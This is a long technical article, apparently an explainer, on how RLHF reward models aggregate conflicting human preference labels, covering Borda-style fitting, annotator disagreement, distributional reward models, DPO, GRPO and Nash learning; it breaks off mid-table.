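Uneven attention or pooling could also explain the excess cyclic component in the Chatbot Arena votes. Preference labels alone aren't enough to tell such explanations apart. Xing proved that for any true rewards and any values of β, some choice of η reproduces the observed shares exactly. If η is known to be zero, the labels are more informative, because the majority then prefers the better response in every pair unless β is zero. Following the majorities would recover the right order in Xing's example, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't.

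### Whether the Borda order is a mistake

In Xing's example, ranking B first is a mistake by any standard, because the annotators share one true reward and it is higher for A. The 55–45 example is harder to judge. The fit wrongly predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. But B is easier to defend as the one response chosen for all 100 people, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last.

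*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that a policy trained purely to maximise the fitted score would always give the response with the highest Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards breadth of acceptability. A response does well if it is acceptable against many alternatives, and badly if it divides people. They also report the standard criticism that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that Borda can give too little weight to a majority's strong preference when another option is widely acceptable as a second choice. Such critics want the system to choose the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every other by a majority) whenever there is one.

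Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. Suppose 36 of the 55 people who rank A first in the 55–45 example pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda count falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, so A comes first. Other voting rules can have this weakness too, but when a reward model is trained, nobody is told that a vote is taking place.

The case for Borda is also weaker because its ranking depends on the comparison set. An election's candidates are fixed in advance, but in RLHF the developer's choice of language models determines which responses are compared.

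Developers who want the majority winner can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. In the 55–45 example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with one label per pair, the majority is just that label. If a random annotator labels each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the remaining 25% of cases form a cycle.

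### What comparisons can't reveal

Other critics want the response with the highest expected utility, the benefit averaged over all annotators. This standard can conflict with majority rule as well as with Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If reading about it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%, the average benefit is 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels favor leaving the grant out.

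In another of their examples, the majorities and expected utility give the same ranking, but the fit contradicts it. A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The expected utilities of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. 60% of people prefer A to B, the same 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. But A's Borda count is 0.60 and B's is 0.65, so the fit ranks B first.

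No method can reliably fix this using comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so even unlimited labels can't distinguish them. Any method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair to prove that comparisons can't in general identify even the order of expected utilities.

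The problem remains even when people's choices are noisy. Procaccia and colleagues proved that when annotators have different rewards, the fitted scores can be arbitrarily far from the population's average rewards, even if every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues write each person's utility for a response as the population average plus a personal deviation. The fit ranks responses by expected utility if the deviations are independent across responses, follow the same distribution, and can differ by small amounts. A response's chance of beating any given opponent then depends only on its average utility, so a higher average also means a higher Borda count. The deviations don't follow the same distribution when some responses divide people more than others, as A does in the example with utilities of 10 and 0.

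## Disagreement that a single score cannot record

If half the annotators choose A over B and half choose B, the fitted reward margin is zero. The two responses then look about equally good from their scores, but three different situations can produce this result.

The annotators may be indifferent, as they might be between two short answers that differ by a word. They may also form two camps with strong and opposite preferences. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. People who want a thorough answer and people who want a quick one could both have strong preferences here. A third possibility, from Xing's model of limited attention, is that one response is much better in a way that most annotators miss. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", and a comparison of responses that really are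 similar "hard because close".

A developer would want to handle these cases differently. If annotators are indifferent, the developer doesn't need to do anything. If they fall into two camps, the developer might want a chatbot that asks how much detail the user wants. If they are missing a real difference, the developer needs annotators with more time or expertise.

Label counts can't distinguish low sensitivity to a large difference in true reward from high sensitivity to a small one. In Xing's model, leaving habits aside, a sensitivity of 0.1 to a true reward difference of 2 gives the same 55% majority as a sensitivity of 2 to a difference of 0.1.

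Asking the same people twice would help to distinguish indifferent annotators from committed ones who are evenly split. An indifferent person repeats their first label half the time, while a committed person always does. But labels from two different people agree half the time in both cases, and a standard reward model doesn't take the annotator's identity as input. Uneven splits have the same problem. A 75% share for A gives a margin of 1.10 whether every annotator picks A three times out of four or three-quarters of them always pick it and the rest never do.

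### Counting what the scores leave out

Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, each with its own log-odds, but four scores have only three independent differences. In general, n responses have n(n − 1)/2 log-odds and n − 1 independent score differences. The other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers are cycle sums, which must be zero when the log-odds are score differences.

| Responses | Log-odds | Free score differences | Numbers lost |
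|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

The scores don't record how the labels split on each pair, so a balanced cycle gets the same equal scores as a set of responses whose labels split evenly on every pair.

Even the pairwise shares leave out a lot about the annotators. There are 24 ways to rank four responses, so it takes 23 numbers to describe how common each ranking is. The pairwise shares reduce these to six, and the scores to three. With three responses, every pair splits evenly if half the annotators rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair also splits evenly if all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of annotators rank B first, compared with none in the other population.

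*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences can't identify such a mix of annotators and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. One person's consistent labels on all three pairs drawn from three responses would give such a ranking, if the dataset recorded that the same person made them.

Compressing the data into scores also has a benefit, as a toy example in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates. When the true preferences fit scores, a reward model can pool information from every comparison that involves a response, whereas a model that learns each pair separately has only that pair's labels. If preferences are close to even and all pairs have the same number of labels, pooling over K responses cuts the variance of an estimated margin to about 2/K of what it would be if each pair were learned separately.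 This is as good as having twice as many labels with four responses, or five times as many with ten. If the preferences don't fit scores, pooling also introduces an error that more labels can't remove.

Most prompts have only two responses, and for these the scores lose only the reason the labels are split. Small margins could still be a useful warning if reward models gave them to new pairs that people disagree about.

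### How often annotators split, and why

Michael Zhang, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* (final version July 2025), using individual annotators' labels from two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compare two responses and say whether their favourite is slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response separately from 1 to 5. The team treated a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also included the high-disagreement pairs left out of the public HelpSteer2 release, which raised the total from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000.

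A pair counts as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

The team then read samples of these pairs to work out why people disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, and the table lists the most common ones.

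| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording or content | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The team concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The table supports this, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators for their reasons. They used 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check whether three readers agreed. The readers' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The row for errors also includes missed differences, since some annotators may not have noticed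 the error or may have thought it unimportant.

Some evidence suggests that indifference is not the main explanation. If most splits came from nearly equal responses, splits should be more common when the two models that wrote the responses are similar in quality. Jha divided MultiPref pairs into thirds by the quality gap between the models. Expert and crowdworker majorities differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third with the smallest gap and 51.4% in the third with the largest. But a model's average quality is only a rough guide to the quality of a single response, and Jha had to use a rule to break the many ties within each group of annotators.

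In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar amount of disagreement in the same datasets. Annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs. This is more than the 39% above, probably because it includes pairs with only slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, 24.3% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Annotators disagreed much less about harmlessness, agreeing fully on 87.1% of MultiPref examples.

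### Predictions on contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* trained two reward models on each dataset, one on majority votes and the other on every annotator's label. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The study then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset and recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

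| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejects the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On diverging pairs, the Bradley–Terry models made predictions similar to those for agreed pairs, even after training on all labels. The pattern is clearer in a second type of reward model, which learns to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. After training on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 0.86 on ties. The average difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and it rose to 1.34 on those where annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

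A larger public Bradley–Terry reward model, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the higher-scoring response an even higher average probability, 0.84 on agreed MultiPref pairs and 0.76 on ties.

The team also measured how well a small margin identifies contested pairs, which have significant preferences in both directions. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random contested pair has a smaller margin than a random pair from the comparison group. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. If the test set has the usual share of contested pairs, it contains only 55 to 75 of them, so scores could easily vary by 0.04 through luck. The results are consistent with margins that carry no information about this kind of disagreement.

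### Why keeping every label is not enough

This result is consistent with the formula for duplicate labels, which gives an evenly split pair a margin of zero, because the formula applies to pairs in the training data. The test used new pairs, so the network had to detect from their text that people would disagree about them.

Conflicting labels shrank the margins, even on pairs where annotators agreed. On agreed MultiPref pairs, training on all labels instead of majority votes lowered the average probability from 0.79 to 0.67, which roughly halves the corresponding log-odds, from 1.32 to 0.71. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found smaller margins after training on vote shares than on majority votes. Halving every margin would not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the margins.

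Scores can also exaggerate a contested preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two responses, however much longer it is. If most training pairs differ by 100 words, and the score is a weight times length, the model learns a weight of about 0.41 per 100 words. Two new responses that differ by 300 words then get scores 1.22 apart, which predicts a 77% majority instead of 60%. A more flexible function of length can't fix this. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words have neighbouring scores 0.41 apart, the shortest and longest must be 0.81 apart, which predicts 69%.

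Pairs on which annotators disagree should not all have margins near zero. If three of four annotators prefer A and the fourth strongly prefers B, the correct Bradley–Terry margin is still 1.10. Pairs that annotators agree are tied do belong near zero, so using small margins to find contested pairs would flag these ties before a three-to-one split, even with a perfectly fitted model. The loss trains the margin to predict which response wins, so a small margin cannot separately indicate strong disagreement.

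### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced two versions for language models in December 2023 to represent hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influenced a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they used.

Their mean-and-variance version gives response A a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation s_A. It treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so

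P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The loss for a label that favours A is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%.

Smaller standard deviations reduce the loss when a label agrees with the order of the means, and larger ones reduce it when the label contradicts that order. When the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so the model can't learn how divisive the responses are from an evenly split pair alone and has to learn it from other comparisons.

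Suppose A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while D and E have means of 1 and −1, both with standard deviations of 0.5. D then beats A 63% of the time, A beats E 63% of the time, and D beats E 99.8% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores that matched the first two figures would predict only 74% for the third. Because A's spread is wide, it still beats the better response, D, 37% of the time and loses to the worse one, E, just as often.

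Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 had a value equal to its number for everyone. A response at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The distributional models correctly assigned a wide spread of values to the responses above 0.8.

The mean-and-variance model still can't represent a majority cycle, because A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's mean is higher. The second version, the categorical model, can represent one. It assigns each response probabilities over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, and its loss again uses the chance that a random score for the winner exceeds a random score for the loser, counting ties as half. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats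 C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible score pairs, even though all three responses average 5.

Predicting more than one number per response also makes the fit harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so pairwise labels can't determine the absolute size of either. Even after fixing the scale and the zero point, a pair of responses still has two free numbers to fit one preference share. In their experiments, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations did not measure disagreement alone.

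One proposal is to add labels that record whether a response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, the mean and standard deviation of its quality score must both be about 1. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2. The two probabilities therefore determine both the mean and the spread. However, the experiments took the threshold labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the resulting spread doesn't come from human disagreement alone.

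### Detecting disagreement on new pairs

*Diverging Preferences* instead used the information already in graded labels. Its version of the mean-and-variance model treats a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. A KL divergence loss trains the model to match the share of annotators who gave each label.

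These fixed boundaries set the scale and make it possible to distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, even on a single pair. Suppose the average score difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.25, the model predicts a tie 95% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, it predicts a tie only 13% of the time and a significant preference 31% of the time in each direction. The Bradley–Terry margin would be zero in both cases.

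They also allowed the two scores to be correlated during training. If a divisive essay and a copy with one typo corrected have mean scores that differ by 0.1, and both have a standard deviation of 3, treating the scores as independent would predict that the corrected copy wins only 51% of the time, although everyone might prefer it. The scores are correlated because people who dislike the essay will dislike both versions.

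For HelpSteer2, the team trained another model to predict how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They used the probability it assigned to the extreme ratings to identify disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, they looked for a small difference in means and a large spread. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of human labels for which the model scored the chosen response higher.

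| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Single predicted rating, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
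| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models scored between 0.582 and 0.648, so they detect some disagreement but would make many mistakes as a filter. Of the two models trained on individual HelpSteer2 ratings, the one that predicted a single number scored 0.481 and the one that predicted the distribution scored 0.648, so richer labels alone weren't enough. The output format isn't the whole explanation either, because the mean-and-variance model did better with graded labels than with winners alone.

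The winner-only version's low accuracy may come from its training setup. Fang and colleagues trained a similar model on MultiPref vote shares, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It got 73.2% of RewardBench comparisons right, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry.

Work from 2026 also supports the claim that models can predict some disagreement from text. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model turns random noise into a score in several steps, and repeated runs give many scores for the same response. Its helpfulness scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of HelpSteer2 responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart. The share rose to 55.5% for responses whose ratings were at least two points apart, and to 63.2% for those with both low and high ratings.

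Separate clusters would have an AUROC of about 0.59 for the wider group and 0.63 for the polarised one if used as a yes-or-no warning. These scores are close to those in the table, although this test concerns individual responses instead of pairs. False alarms are a serious limitation, since more than a third of the responses with little human disagreement also produced separate clusters.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

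The criterion behind a label can be hidden context too. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for about half the comparisons and the more harmless one for the rest. If a developer pools the labels without recording the criterion, a harmful but informative answer can appear nearly tied with a refusal. Suppose 90% of helpfulness labels favour the answer, but only 5% of harmlessness labels do. An equal mix gives it 47.5% of the labels and a margin of −0.10, although each set of labels clearly favours one response.

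Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both together. For the distributional models they calculated explained variance, which compares how much the mean score varies between responses with the average spread within each response's distribution:

variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance).

Doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't affect this ratio. It was 0.89 for the mean-and-variance model trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the combined data. The categorical model's ratios were lower but followed the same pattern, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. By this measure, hidden context accounted for more of the variation in both models when they were trained on the combined data, even though that data didn't show which criterion applied to which label.

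They then tested ordinary reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test case had one safe and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness labels would be a poor solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the combined model's result to Borda aggregation, in which a harmful response can be helpful enough to outrank a refusal. The experiment shows that pooling the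 labels affects the scores, but it doesn't separate the effect of Borda aggregation from the effects of shared network weights.

Predicting a distribution didn't solve the problem by itself. With responses ranked by mean score, the mean-and-variance model put the harmful response first in 30.5% of cases and the categorical model in 32.1%, both worse than the ordinary combined model. But the spread contained useful information. For a prompt requesting an article on how to cut down a stop sign, the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance. Ranking responses by the score that each had only a 1% chance of falling below reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, respectively, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at about 66%.

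## What a policy trained on these scores does

Training a policy on these scores can turn a tiny reward margin into a strong habit. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy, the language model it started as. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

(average score of responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

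If the policy can take any probabilities, the best one is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π* and solve the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

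For two responses, the solution implies

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

If two responses have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. After a balanced cycle, if the reference policy gave A seven times as often as C, the trained policy does too, at any β. If the prompt also has lower-scoring responses, A, B and C all gain probability from them, in the same proportion.

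### How β amplifies small margins

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. The fitted margin is the log-odds of the labels, and dividing it by β gives the trained policy's log-odds, so the policy's odds are the label odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of labels favour A, the label odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 1 the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the labels. At β = 0.5 it gives A 69% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. If only 51% of labels favour A, the policy still gives A 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

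A low β also hides the shrinkage that random flips cause. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, the flips lower A's share of the policy's responses from 90% to 74% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, A gets more than 99.99% with or without the flips. When β is small, the order of the scores matters far more than their size, and with cyclic labels that order can be accidental.

The cycle in which one label appears twice had fitted scores of 0 for A, −0.42 for C and −0.84 for B. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy outputs A 48% of the time, C 31% and B 21%. At β = 0.1 it outputs A 98.5% of the time, even though every label that compares A with C favours C. The table also includes the cycle with 101, 100 and 100 copies of the three labels. In that cycle, the scores span only 0.013.

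| β | A's share, copies 2, 1, 1 | A's share, copies 101, 100, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 33.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 56% |

The reference policy can still outweigh the scores. At β = 0.1, the scores from the first cycle multiply the odds of A over C by about 66, so the trained policy still produces C more often than A if the reference policy produced C more than about 66 times as often as A.

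Lowering β can offset shrunken margins, but it has side effects. The solution depends only on r/β, so if noise has halved every margin, halving β restores the original policy. But halving β also doubles the effect of every arbitrary margin, and it can't correct for margins that shrank by different amounts. A low β also doesn't always make the policy decisive where it should be. In the earlier example of pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, a policy at β = 0.1 would still give the harmful answer 27% of the time.

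Some systems skip policy training and use the reward model when answering. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. No β softens this choice, so even a tiny margin decides it. With a uniform reference policy over A, B and C, the system returns A whenever at least one sample is A, which happens 80% of the time with four samples and 99.8% with sixteen.

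### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. It uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of response y, which the formula above justifies up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. The loss for a winner w and a loser l is

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

Each response still has one number, so the results about cycles still apply. For a balanced cycle, the loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among A, B and C. For the cycle with one repeated label and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when A's odds against C are 66 times those under the reference policy, as in two-stage training.

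Published values of β differ widely. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) sets it to 0.5, while *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) sets it to 0.01. At 0.01, the loss on a pair with a 51% majority is lowest when the policy gives the preferred response 98% of the time. Training may stop well before that point, because the log of the probability ratio has to move by 100 times the margin.

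When a pair has only one label, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other, just as the loss in reward-model training keeps falling as the score gap widens. The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of labelled responses. Multiplying the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so the labels don't determine how much probability should go to responses outside the dataset.

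### Flat rewards and rescaled rewards

The formula for the best policy doesn't show how long training takes to get there. Policy-gradient methods draw responses from the current policy, score them, and make the above-average ones more likely. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number per response, the reward pushes A's number by

π(A) × (r_A − average score).

Equal scores produce no push, and nearly equal scores produce a very weak one.

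Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a bound on training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, then, other things equal, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3). The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

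For a uniform policy, the variance is 0.117 in the 2, 1, 1 cycle and about 0.00003 in the 101, 100, 100 cycle, a ratio of about 4,000. If every training prompt resembled the second cycle rather than the first, the minimum training time would be about 16 times as long. In a mixed dataset, clear prompts keep the average variance up, so training as a whole needn't slow down, but the contested prompts contribute little to it.

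Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly under a reward model that orders every pair correctly, if the model's margins are small enough. The policy can improve quickly under a model that gets almost every pair wrong but scores one good response far above the rest.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback prompts, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the reward models they compared were ordinary Bradley–Terry models. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but with smaller margins. On a common scale, its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance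 and −0.40 with accuracy. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

None of these reward models was trained on deliberately conflicting labels, so applying the result to contested prompts is an inference. The result suggests that if contradictory labels leave two responses almost tied, training may end before an arbitrary difference in their scores has much effect on the policy.

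Some training methods remove that protection. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains A, B and C once each, the rescaled scores in the 2, 1, 1 cycle are 1.22 for A, 0 for C and −1.22 for B. The rescaled scores in the 101, 100, 100 cycle are almost the same, although the original margins were more than 60 times smaller. Three responses with an uncontested order and evenly spaced scores would also get these values.

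Dividing a prompt's rewards by their spread has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by that spread. The standard deviation in the 101, 100, 100 cycle is about 0.005, so the penalty on that prompt becomes nearly 200 times weaker relative to the reward. Exactly equal scores would still not move the policy, but a neural network almost never produces them. Even a balanced cycle would therefore push the policy at full strength, in a direction set by starting weights or by features that won on other prompts.

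Razin and colleagues put each whole reward model on a common scale, which doesn't have this effect because small margins on contested prompts stay small relative to the other margins. They also ran GRPO, but their aim was to compare public reward models across several language models rather than to test how GRPO treats near-ties.

### Treating preferences as a game

A policy trained on these scores can lose badly to another policy. In the earlier 75% cycle in which the dataset compares A with B twice as often as the other pairs, a policy trained with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 gives A 87% of the time. In 71% of comparisons, annotators would prefer the response from a policy that always gives C.

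Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback to find a policy that has no such rival. As Liu and colleagues describe it in their paper on majority cycles, developers first train a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. They then train two policies against each other, each to produce the response that the model predicts people will prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival. In practice, a KL penalty also keeps both policies near the reference policy.

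In the 75% cycle, the equilibrium without a penalty gives A, B and C one-third each. If a policy gives them with probabilities a, b and c, its win rate is 0.5 + 0.25(c − b) against a rival that always gives A, 0.5 + 0.25(a − c) against always B, and 0.5 + 0.25(b − a) against always C. All three win rates are at least one half only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, which makes the probabilities equal.

The equilibrium depends on the preference shares, so comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't change it if the preference model learns the shares correctly. A missing pair is still a problem, because the preference model has to estimate its share from similar responses. The problem is worse for the scalar approach, because when the dataset omits A against C, the scores rank A first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that a policy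 trained without a penalty then always gives A.

Equilibrium probabilities don't measure quality, though. In the earlier unbalanced cycle, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 73% and C beats A 62%. Each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%, which gives 34% for A, 18% for B and 47% for C. C gets the most because it beats A, yet the Bradley–Terry fit scores it lowest.

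Pásztor and colleagues object to random answers where users need consistency. In their alternative, one policy answers first, and a second policy sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Without a penalty, the first policy can choose the response with the best worst case. In the unbalanced cycle this is A, which wins at least 38% of the time against any reply. The second policy then answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. In tests on language models, the second policy beat both the scalar-reward and Nash baselines, while the first performed about as well as the Nash baseline. The second policy has the advantage of seeing an answer before writing its own, so its success doesn't show that cycles were common in the data.

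Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, whereas scalar-reward training tends to settle on one response when fully optimised. But when there is a majority winner, the equilibrium policy gives only that response. In the earlier 55–45 example, it always gives A, which 45 people rank last, while a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry scores gives B 99.5% of the time at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy.

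They also proved that majority winners become rare as the number of responses n grows. With three labelers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n. This result depends on the same random-ranking models as their theorem on cycles, so the same doubts about small panels apply.

The same idea works without training. *Best-of-Nash*, from *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), draws N responses as best-of-N does, but predicts the preference for each pair and computes the equilibrium over the samples. Given one sample each of A, B and C from a balanced cycle, it returns each with probability one-third.

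Full Nash training takes a lot of computation, and practical versions lose some of its distinctive properties. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented one of these, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In its exact form, each round scores a response by its expected win rate against the current policy, then applies the exponential formula above with the current policy as the reference. If preferences are cyclic and the policy gives A too often, C's win rate rises and the next round shifts probability to C. The policies from individual rounds can keep circling, but their average converges to the equilibrium.

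The practical version has a language model rate each response separately on a rubric, builds pairs from responses with very different ratings, and trains on them with DPO. Tsai and colleagues say that this version doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees. In a single run with GPT-4o as teacher, rater and judge, it still raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. That gain can't come from representing cyclic preferences, because separate ratings put the responses in order, and pairs built from them can't form a cycle within a round.

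### Policies trained with pairwise preference models

Zhang and colleagues tested their pairwise preference model on cycles, and also trained policies with it and with a Bradley–Terry model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of training with each model. They measured the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table gives the results after the third round.

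| Preference model size and training method | Raw win rate, Bradley–Terry | Raw win rate, pairwise | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, pairwise | Extra length, pairwise |
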